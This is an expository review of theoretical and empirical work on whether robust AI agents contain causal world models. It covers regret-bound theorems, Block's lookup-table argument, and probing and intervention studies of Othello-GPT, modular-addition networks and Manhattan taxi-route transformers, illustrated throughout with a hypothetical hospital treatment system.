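The theorem requires the failure rate to stay low for *every* goal up to the given depth, which no realistic agent is likely to manage. To see what happens without this assumption, Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Longer records produced more capable agents. At every depth, every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. A simplified version of the extraction procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle, which matches the theorem's bound.

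These environments were very small, and the average error can be low even when some probabilities are far off. Still, the experiment suggests that the worst-case assumption is stronger than the method needs. The proof also uses only a small part of the set of goals, about n for each transition, where n is the goal depth. In an environment of this size, with 2,000 possible transitions, that is roughly 100,000 goals at a depth of 50.

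### Why new goals require less causal knowledge

A list of transition probabilities contains some causal information, because it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. But it contains less than a causal model does, and in particular it does not determine how variables influence each other at the same moment.

Suppose a hospital system records whether a patient has an infection and a fever every morning, then chooses a treatment. To pursue any goal involving those two variables, it needs to know how likely each combination of them is tomorrow, given today's combination and the treatment. In almost all cases those probabilities, like the ordinary ward's records, are consistent both with infection causing fever and with fever causing infection. The system could therefore achieve every such goal as often as possible, and we still could not infer the direction of causation from its policy.

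The direction would matter if someone else intervened, as with the fever drug on the ward. If the drug were one of the system's own treatments, the transition probabilities would already include its effects. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They suggest that different abilities might correspond to different levels of causal knowledge, much like those in Pearl's hierarchy.

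If a general-purpose system handles a great variety of tasks in one hospital, that supports a weaker version of premise 1, in which the policy determines what the system's own actions do, but not the claim that the policy determines what would happen under every intervention.

### Average regret and random choices

Testers usually measure average scores, and many real agents choose partly at random. Nayebi covers both by treating each test as a bet. An event has some true probability, and the agent bets that it will happen or that it will not. Let m be the distance of the true probability from one half, and let w be the probability that the agent places the worse bet. The regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is then

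w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

For an event with an 80 percent chance, m is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. An agent with a regret of 0.03 on this bet picks the wrong side only 4 percent of the time. For an event with a 51 percent chance, an agent could pick the wrong side every time and still have a regret below 0.04. Low regret therefore guarantees good predictions only when the odds are clearly uneven.

Nayebi applies this to the either-or goals described above and gets a bound on the average error with two main parts. One part shrinks as the goals get deeper, as before. The other is always larger than the average regret, however deep the goals are. A low average regret still allows total failures, which deeper goals cannot correct. For example, an agent could be completely wrong about one transition in twenty, perfect on the rest, and still have an average regret of no more than 0.05.

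*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) still requires the agent to do well on every goal but allows it to randomise. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would carry no information about the door. Even when the failure rate is below that limit, randomness reduces accuracy. With P = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.2, the new error bound is about 0.21, nearly twice the bound for a deterministic agent.

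In a separate result in the same paper, Cifuentes shows that simpler tests are enough for a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half. A goal such as "at most seven openings in ten pushes" combines every order in which those openings could occur. The simpler tests have the agent choose between two runs, one in which the door opens on each of the next r pushes and one in which it stays shut on each of the next s. For example, if an optimal agent prefers a single opening to two failures in a row, then P is at least (1 − P)², and therefore at least 0.38. Varying r and s narrows the range, and the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original bound. The agent also has to be competent at far fewer goals, although their number still grows exponentially with depth.

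### Hidden state

Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds when the agent receives only partial or noisy signs of the true state, as when a doctor has to infer a disease from symptoms and test results. Surprisingly, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

The choice of goals explains this. The goals refer to the true state, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. They also have no time limit, so after the first move, wandering at random works as well as any other plan. Only the first move, when the agent picks one of the two goals, depends on the transition probability. As Cifuentes acknowledges, an agent would not need to know the underlying environment if the goals concerned only its observations, and adding a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The result is a weak guide to real systems because people usually judge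 them by outcomes they can observe within a reasonable time.

Nayebi instead uses tests in which the agent bets on whether a specified series of actions will produce observations within a given set. These bets cannot in general reveal the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. They might still reveal the probabilities of the observations themselves.

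Even this fails if the bets are fair, meaning that the agent only bets for or against each event. Suppose a patient has either a bacterial or a viral infection, bacterial is more likely, and all later lab results will point to whichever it is. The best policy is to bet on any set of results that includes the bacterial one and against any set that excludes it, whether the chance of a bacterial infection is 60 percent or 90 percent. An agent could therefore bet perfectly on every test, and its choices would not distinguish the two cases.

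The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 70 percent lottery but not to an 80 percent one, an observer can infer that the probability is somewhere in between. The lottery has the same function as the outbreak in the original proof. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

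2δ + 1/(4K²)

Ten lotteries and no regret give a typical error of at most 0.05. An average regret of just 0.01 raises that to 0.15.

### Memory and counterfactuals

The memory theorem also comes from Nayebi. In this theorem, an agent's memory is whatever it retains of its past observations and actions, so its choices depend on the past only through that memory.

Suppose two patients have no fever this morning. One has been well all week, and the other took a fever-suppressing drug last night. The agent bets on whether each will have a fever by evening if given no more of the drug. If the chance is 20 percent for the first patient and 80 percent for the second, the correct bets are opposite. But if both histories leave the agent in the same memory state, it has to bet the same way on both patients, or randomise with the same probabilities. Either way, its chances of being wrong about the two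 patients add up to 1, so by the formula for bets its average regret over the pair is 0.375.

An agent with low regret therefore cannot merge many pairs of histories that need opposite bets. If every such pair is at least this clear-cut and the average regret is 0.03, the agent's memory can merge the two histories in at most 8 percent of the cases tested.

This gives premise 2 some support, because it shows that the two histories must leave the agent in different internal states and that the difference must affect its output. But this is close to a truism, since a system that answers the same question differently must differ somewhere inside. The theorem does not require the states to encode a probability or a cause, or to have any form that a probe could find, so a system that stored every past observation word for word would satisfy it.

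Nayebi gets a stronger conclusion by assuming that the memory keeps only the distinctions that the bets require. Any two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests must then have the same memory states, up to relabelling. This assumption is demanding, because a large network trained for many purposes will usually keep more distinctions than a single set of bets requires.

As in the catheter example, none of these tests can identify counterfactuals. Nayebi proves this with two environments, which we can picture as hospital wards. On the first ward, half the patients recover with either of two treatments and half with neither. On the second, half recover only with treatment A and half only with treatment B. Each treatment cures half the patients on both wards, so an agent that cannot tell in advance which kind of patient it has will score the same on both, whatever it does. But a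 patient who recovered on A would also have recovered on B in the first ward, and would not have in the second. Testing more treatments on more patients does not help, because nobody can see the same patient's response to both. The exception is a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome in each state.

### Distinctions that the tests do not require

An agent with only one goal illustrates how little an observer can infer about an environment from a policy. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m actions. The agent sees the current state and follows a policy that is exactly optimal for one reward function. The observer starts by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely.

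There are mⁿ deterministic policies, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. Since the labels on the actions are arbitrary, each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to

n log₂ m

bits of information. The figure is the same for any reward function that is not constant, and for short-term and long-term rewards. For 20 states and 5 actions it is about 46 bits. That environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so a single goal leaves almost all of the detail open. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form in which an agent holds the information.

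This fits with the finding that immediate goals set no limit on each door's probability. If an agent prefers one door to another, we can infer that the first is more likely to open. That rules out half of all possible pairs of probabilities, which is one bit of information, but the first door's probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

We can learn more about an agent's environment from its reward estimates when they cover more goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) study agents that calculate a Q-value for each available action, which is an estimate of the future reward from taking it. In a maze with one goal and no randomness, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal, so the Q-values do not show which of two equally distant squares a move leads to. A second goal can distinguish the squares if it is closer to one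 than the other. They prove that when outcomes involve chance, a finite environment can be recovered from exact Q-values for as many goals as it has states, provided the goals are suitably varied.

In their experiments, far fewer goals were often enough. They trained an agent to control a simulated robot arm using four goals, all for the arm's position. The model they extracted from its Q-values was accurate enough to train new policies that reached target velocities almost as well as possible. So an agent's outputs can determine more of its model than its tests require. However, Q-values are richer evidence than choices, and an observer who sees only what a system does would not have them.

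A model can also leave out situations that the agent never enters. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent gets noisy readings of a hidden switch that is either on or off. One action resets the switch at random and the other leaves it alone. Predicting the readings under every possible sequence of actions takes a model with infinitely many states, because each further reading during a long wait changes the odds that the switch is on. But if a controller never waits more than two steps before resetting, a finite model can predict its interactions perfectly. That model could still give no prediction for a longer wait.

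To achieve low regret, a system needs to make only the distinctions that affect its test score. Nayebi makes the more general point that what an agent must contain depends on the family of tasks. A tester who wants to know whether a hospital system treats infection as the cause of fever therefore needs at least one test where the two possible causal directions lead to different decisions, such as the ward with the fever drug. Success on wards where the best treatment is the same for both directions would not help answer the question, however many wards were tested.

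## Whether a model that behaviour determines is inside the system

Premise 2 is that if a system's policy determines a causal model, the system also represents that model. The theorems do not prove this, and the case for it rests on other arguments.

### Informational equivalence

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model. They mean that anyone who could answer a causal question with the model could also answer it with the policy. In the catheter example, someone could use the causal model to find that half the patients would have the infection if everyone had a catheter, or work out the same figure from the point where the system switches treatments.

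Two things can be equivalent in this sense but have very different forms. A table of distances between every pair of towns determines a map of the towns, except for its orientation and whether it is mirrored. But no entry in the table gives a town's position, and a driver could use the table to find the nearest town without working out a map.

Richens and colleagues mostly respect this distinction. They decline to make "deeper epistemological claims" about what an agent knows, and they aim to recover the environment's actual dynamics, not the "subjective world model" that the agent uses to choose its actions. But in their conclusion, they write that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of those activations.

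A model that behaviour determines is inside the system only in a weak sense. When an observer asks the hospital system one question, the activations determine one choice. On the ward where everyone has a catheter, that choice is "B" if the outbreak infects 10 percent of patients and "A" if it infects 30 percent. The activations don't have to contain the infection rate in either case. The observer calculates that rate from the answers to several questions, but the network may never calculate it. Levine points out this gap in the theorem.

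### The lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument against inferring internal processes from behaviour. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible typed conversation up to a certain length. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and replies with the next line. It could pass a conversation test of that length as well as a person. Block argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers did all the thinking when they compiled the list.

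We can build a similar machine for the hospital ward. With two yes-or-no variables, infection and catheter use, there are 16 combinations of local interventions. For each one, the machine stores the antibiotic's expected advantage over treatment B:

- −0.25 on the ordinary ward
- −0.1 if everyone has a catheter
- −0.4 if nobody has a catheter
- +0.4 if everyone has the infection

and so on for the rest. To handle a mixture, it multiplies each entry by the probability of that intervention and adds up the results. If an outbreak infects a random 20 percent of patients on the ward where everyone has a catheter, the sum is

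0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0

which is the switching point from the original example. Sixteen stored numbers are therefore enough for zero regret under infinitely many mixtures.

Another machine could store the causal graph and its three probabilities, and calculate each advantage when someone asks. The two machines would make the same choice on every ward in the theorem's family, and an observer would extract the same causal model from both. But only the graph machine has a part that stands for the effect of catheters on infection. In the other machine's table, that effect appears only as a difference between entries, and the machine never calculates that difference.

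The two machines behave differently if the hospital changes the goal, for example by lowering the score of treatment B from 0.6 to 0.4. The graph machine can use the new score with its old probabilities. The table machine will make mistakes until someone corrects all 16 entries, because each one combines an infection rate with the old score.

Premise 2 therefore does not hold for every possible system, but it might still hold for the systems people are likely to build.

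### The reply from size

The usual reply is that lookup tables quickly become too large. If the hospital's environment has 20 yes-or-no variables, each with the same four local interventions as before, the number of combinations is

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. Testing one per second would take about 35,000 years. A causal model of the same environment could be tiny. If each variable has at most three direct causes, the model needs no more than 20 × 2³ = 160 probabilities, plus a list of arrows.

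Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, make this reply while defending the claim that agents need world models. Their example is a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. A table would need an entry for every variation in the weather, the reliability of the buses, the time available and the person's goals. If a situation had no entry, the system could only interpolate from similar ones. That works if similar situations call for similar actions, but it can fail badly if features of the environment interact in unexpected ways.

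Block answered the objection from size by saying that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was making a point about the concept of intelligence. That is reasonable for his purpose, but someone who wants to know what is inside an actual hospital network can reasonably ignore machines that nobody could build.

This table is less clearly impossible to build. At two bytes per entry, it would take up 2.2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The hard part is finding out what the entries should be, but a developer who already had a good simulator of the hospital could generate them automatically. The resulting system would contain no causal model, although its developer had used one to generate the entries.

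The count also applies to the theorem's whole family of interventions, but testers can try only a small part of it. If a hospital tests a system on the same 1,000 wards that the developer used for training, a table of 1,000 stored answers would pass. Tests on new wards drawn at random from the whole family are much better evidence, because a system that had memorised a million answers would have one for only about one in a million of those wards.

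Even random tests can be easier than they look. If the score depends only on infection, half of the random interventions set every patient's infection status directly, so the system can choose the best treatment without knowing what causes infection. A tester would learn more from wards where the intervention changes infection only through its causes.

### What compression implies about format

If a network succeeds across the whole family and is far too small to store the table, it must use regularities in the correct answers. A causal process produces those regularities. The graph, its 160 probabilities and the scores determine all 1.1 trillion entries, so we should expect the network's weights to reflect the causal structure in some way.

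This does not show the format in which the system stores the information. A system can reliably select the best action without containing a structure that predicts the outcome of each action, contrary to what Adlam and colleagues argue. It can identify which option is better without predicting how good either one is. On the ward where everyone has a catheter, it could store the rule "choose the antibiotic if the outbreak infects more than 20 percent", with no separate value for the infection rate.

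A list of rules can also be shorter than a table without being a causal model. On the two-variable ward, catheters make no difference once an intervention has fixed everyone's infection status. One rule for "everyone infected" and another for "nobody infected" can therefore replace eight of the 16 entries, which leaves ten items. A larger environment could allow many formats of intermediate length, some closer to a table and some closer to a graph. Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that in non-quantum systems the difference between modelling an environment and matching it to past cases is a matter of degree.

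They also cite Richens and colleagues as evidence that a network trained on data from a structured environment must "in effect" be using a causal world model. This claim goes beyond what Richens and colleagues' theorem proves. Nayebi's memory theorem does not prove the rest, because it does not specify the format of the memory.

### Networks with the same answers and different internals

Researchers have compared trained networks that behave alike to see whether they also work alike internally. A well-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 this way. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in circles.

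Zhong and colleagues identified two algorithms that use these circles. In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. In the "pizza" algorithm, it finds the midpoint between them and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, and 91.4 percent with three.

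Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so the networks gave the same answer for every possible input. But their full outputs were different. A network gives every candidate answer c a score and picks the highest. For inputs a and b, the contribution of one circle to that score is roughly

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

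where w depends on the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both formulas favour the correct answer, but the pizza network's score also depends on how far apart a and b are. An observer who saw only the answers could not distinguish the networks, while one who saw the scores could.

Later work by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), suggests that the two kinds of network are more alike than they first seemed. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and studied groups of related neurons together instead of one neuron at a time. In both published networks, the first layer arranged the inputs in a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory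 but does not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a method common to the two. Each group of neurons responds most strongly to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together identify the answer, though according to the paper the networks still differ at a lower level.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a clearer difference in networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of added together. The first layer of these networks forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. But they regard the disc as a flattened torus, so they still place all the networks in one family.

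The clock and the pizza are therefore weaker evidence against premise 2 than they appeared in 2023. Whether two networks have "the same" internals depends on the level of description. A causal model is fairly abstract, so two networks could differ in every neuron and still both represent one. However, perfect accuracy on every possible input did not show how the networks worked, and researchers had to examine the activations to make progress.

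*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a starker contrast between networks that each draw a single picture, taking a pixel's coordinates as input and giving its colour as output. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues then trained another network to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method.

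The two networks produce the same value at every pixel, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up paper, treats such a picture as a display of the network's behaviour over all inputs. The networks are very different inside. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while changes to the trained network's weights tend to distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it handles a single regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because a change to one feature disturbs others. They compare it to software with the same logic copied into many files.

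A hospital network could be fractured in the same way. It might have one set of neurons for the effect of infection on fever in children, another for adults, and a third for patients on a particular drug. It could do well on all the tested wards, and a researcher might find each set, but no single part of the network would represent the causal relation.

Wider tests might reveal such fractures. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) discusses networks that learn y = |x| from examples between −1 and 1. A network built by hand to capture the symmetry gives the right answer for every x, while most networks trained from scratch fit the training data but go wrong outside the interval. But even a well-organised network can extend the pattern differently, for example as a repeating triangle wave, which matches |x| between −1 and 1 but gives 0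 instead of 2 at x = 2.

Other differences appear only when a network learns something new. Lehman and Stanley took networks with matching outputs and repeatedly retrained them on part of their inputs, first towards a variation of the original pattern and then back again. They measured how well the networks still performed on the remaining inputs. Networks with a unified organisation forgot substantially less. If a hospital regularly updates its system, two networks that pass the same tests today could therefore behave differently after the next update.

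These networks show that different internal organisations can produce the same behaviour over every input. However, they are very small, and none is an agent that has to adapt to interventions, so they do not show how often a robust agent would lack a causal model.

### Robust success as evidence of representation

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) is more favourable to the inference from success to representation. Shea considers systems that evolution, learning or design has shaped to achieve an outcome from many starting points and in many conditions. An animal that can find its way home from anywhere in its territory is an example. Such success needs explaining, and representations can explain it. But Shea also requires the system to have internal states that correlate with the relevant features of the world or share their structure, and to produce the outcome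 by processing those states.

On this view, a hospital system's success on many new wards is a good reason to expect that it represents something about patients and treatments, since luck would explain that success poorly. But the table machine also seems to meet Shea's conditions. Its entries correspond to the advantages of one treatment over another, and it uses them to choose. It represents those advantages without representing the causal graph. Robust success is therefore better evidence that a system represents facts relevant to its decisions than that it represents them as a causal model.

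Virgo and colleagues, whose theorem lets an observer attribute beliefs to any good regulator, take a different view. They think a model depends partly on the observer, who has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, what the system's goal is, and how it achieves that goal. Different choices lead the observer to attribute different beliefs to the system, and Virgo and colleagues do not think the system itself determines which are correct.

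Virgo and colleagues illustrate the range of cases with a doorstop and a detective. An observer can interpret the doorstop as believing that the door is in one of the acceptable positions, but this belief never changes because the doorstop has only one internal state. The detective's beliefs change with each new clue, and the detective relies on them to solve the case. The theorem applies to both, but Virgo and colleagues think only the detective's model is worth taking seriously.

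If having a model only means that such an interpretation is possible, premise 2 is easy to satisfy but not very useful. The doorstop has only one state, so measuring it would reveal nothing about the door. A regulator who hopes to read a hospital network's activations needs them to vary with the facts of interest. Robustness across wards that need different treatments at least rules out anything as trivial as the doorstop.

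Richens and colleagues avoid this kind of interpretation in their theorem. They point out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and goals even to an agent that acts completely at random, and that this would show nothing about what the agent had learned. Their procedure instead recovers probabilities that the observer can check against the environment. A successful check confirms that the policy determines the right model, but both the table machine and the graph machine would pass it.

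Premise 2 still leaves open how much work the observer may do. To extract a causal model from the table machine, the observer has to supply the scores, choose the questions and do the algebra. Richens and colleagues raise a similar concern about probes, because it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. If the observer could calculate without limit, every system whose policy determines a model would also count as representing it, and the premise would be true by definition. For the premise to make a real claim about the network, the observer must be able to read the model with a simple method, and the network itself must use what the observer reads.

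### Which of the three claims behaviour can establish

Behaviour can establish that a system's policy determines a causal model if regret is low across the theorem's family of interventions. It cannot establish that the network represents that model, but it can provide evidence that it does. The best tests for representation would vary the goals as well as the wards. If a system still chose well after the hospital changed the scores, it would probably have some way of separating infection rates from the value of each treatment, because a lookup table would need new entries for every goal.

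Behaviour provides much weaker evidence about the network's mechanism. Even if the hospital system represents the infection rate and the effect of catheters, it could combine them in many different orders and still reach the same decision.

Poor performance doesn't prove that a system has no model, either. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn an accurate world model but plan too badly to achieve its goals. Their extraction procedure might then miss the model, while a probe of the agent's activations could find it.

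## What probing and intervening on activations have found

Researchers have tested premise 2 on networks whose behaviour and activations they could measure. Most are small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to continue board games or taxi rides. The environments are artificial, but the researcher knows the true state at every step and can check the activations against it. A causal model of such an environment consists of the current state and the rules by which each move changes it.

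These networks predict the next move in a sequence. They do not adapt to a description of an intervention, so Richens and Everitt's theorem does not apply to them directly. They can still show whether robust behaviour and represented structure tend to occur together.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as the network. Suppose one layer of the hospital network still contains all the information in the patient's record. A large enough probe could learn to diagnose infection from that information, and its predictions would be accurate even if the network itself had never computed which patients were infected.

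One safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry some information about the input, so the probe's score shows how well it can do without the network's training. Another safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. In the hospital example, a researcher could give each drug name in the records an arbitrary label, A or B, and train a probe to predict the labels. The labels are meaningless, so the probe can only memorise them. If it predicts them about as well as it predicts infection, its success with infection is weak evidence about the network.

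A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the activations, has less capacity to memorise or compute than a more complex probe. But it can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers debated how complex a probe should be and never settled the question.

Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes, so researchers also have to change the activations and check the effect on the output.

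### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To find the legal moves, a player needs to know the colours of discs all over the board, but a list of past moves does not show these colours directly.

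In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received only the sequence of squares played, with no information about the rules or the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games could not explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network, its error rate was still only 0.02 percent on games it had never seen.

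Linear probes for the colour of each square had error rates above 20 percent at every layer. The error rate of nonlinear probes fell to 1.7 percent in the trained network but stayed at about 26 percent in an untrained one.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the board. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different state there, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 when the network's original predictions were scored against the same altered board. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, so the network used the edited board even in positions unlike any in its training data.

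*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the state of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this concern by training linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes that predicted whether each disc was black or white.

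A black disc belongs to the player about to move on odd-numbered turns and to the opponent on even-numbered ones. Working out its colour requires combining ownership with the turn number, which a weighted sum cannot do. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect colour rather than ownership, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a network lacks a representation. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations, which left only 0.10 errors per position.

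The original edits changed several layers in succession. In their 2025 paper on what counts as a world model, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to conflict with their definition, which ideally calls for a change at a single point that all later computation depends on. They suggest thinking of the activations as scratch paper on which many layers gradually build the board while also using it.

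The network also seems to have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found positions, starting around the middle of the game, where the correct moves appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. These positions became more common towards the end, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions.

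### Local rules and changed rules

Later work, from 2024, suggested that Othello-GPT computes the board by combining many rules of thumb, some of which correct the mistakes of others, rather than by applying the much tidier rules of the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that the 2024 researchers, a different group, identified. It responds when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule covers only a small part of the board, and it is sometimes wrong because it ignores who owns the discs.

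Singh and colleagues automated the search for these rules by fitting decision trees, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions, to predict each neuron's activity from the board. In one layer, small trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a square legal. When that pattern made the square legal, the probability of playing there fell below 1 percent of its original value in 5.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent when a different pattern did.

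The effect is specific but small, so the network must have other ways of predicting the same moves. More than half the neurons in that layer did not fit a compact rule, and *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* offers mild evidence that individual neurons do not carry out such rules at all.

Othello-GPT therefore represents and uses the state of the board, which corresponds to the variables of a causal model. But its method of updating the board does not appear to mirror the few general rules that govern the game. It may instead consist of many overlapping local rules, which would resemble the fractured organisation that Kumar and colleagues found in their picture-drawing network.

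In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) studied networks trained on variants of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, while the starting board and the test for a legal move stay the same, so the change is an intervention on a single mechanism. Networks that learned both this game and ordinary Othello represented the board in largely the same way in each. Probes trained on one game could change the network's predictions in the other almost as well as probes trained on that other game.

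Chawla and colleagues also found a part of the network that tracked which game was being played. By altering it, they could control which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both. However, the networks had been trained on both games, so the experiment did not test whether they could adapt to a rule that was not in their training.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules in the activations of the original network. Their linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and identify which rule an illegal move broke. They left it to future work to test whether changing these activations would make the network play illegal moves, so their results show that the information can be read from the activations but not that the network uses it. They also found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises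 to 7.1 percent near the end of the game, a weakness that may not show up in an error rate based only on its top prediction.

### The taxi networks

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it may seem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions without any information about the board.

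Their main experiment used transformers trained on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each set of directions listed an origin, a destination, and then moves such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next move nearly 100 percent of the time, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection in 91 to 99 percent of cases.

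Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated equivalent situations alike. If two taxis are at the same intersection with the same destination, any route open to one is open to the other, however they got there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 for recognising this. Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's rides, and it had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. The map drawn from correct rides with random errors added at the network's error rate was much closer to the real one.

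The networks also differed in how well they handled detours. Without detours, the shortest-route network completed 99 percent of its rides with no illegal moves. This fell to 69 percent when random legal moves replaced 1 percent of its choices, and to 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The random-walk network was far more robust, completing 97 percent of rides when random legal moves replaced half its choices and 74 percent when they replaced three-quarters. It did worse, at 51 percent, when the replacement was always the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

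Two Othello networks performed very differently on the same test. The one trained on random games completed at least 96 percent of games legally, even when half its moves were replaced with random ones. The one trained on championship games fell from 100 percent to 5 percent when a tenth of its moves were replaced. Li and colleagues had read the board from both networks, although their best probe had an error of 9.4 percent on the championship network. That network had also trained on fewer than 150,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

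### A faithful map with unreliable navigation

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were very far from recovering the true street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the transformer trained on random walks and found a highly accurate map.

Beckmann and colleagues identified a pattern of activations for each intersection. In new rides, these patterns gave the taxi's location with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. To test whether the network used the patterns, they "teleported" taxis that were one move from their destination by subtracting the pattern for the current intersection and adding the pattern for a different one. In 200 trials, the network made the move that would reach the destination from the new location 93 percent of the time. When they added patterns for random intersections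 instead, the network made that move only 8 percent of the time.

The network also represents the streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a move. For 76.6 percent of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most. This comes closer to a represented causal model than the Othello results, because it includes the effects of actions as well as the current state.

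The network may not use everything that Beckmann and colleagues could read from it. They could predict latitude and longitude almost perfectly from the intersection patterns, but they did not show that the network uses these coordinates. A probe could also partly predict the coordinates from an untrained network, which is why probing results need to be compared with that baseline.

The network's navigation fails because it sometimes misrepresents the taxi's location. It represents thousands of intersections in a space with only a few hundred important dimensions, so their patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. If a ride has already lasted a long time and the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training, the signal for the taxi's true location weakens. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may output a move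 that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location.

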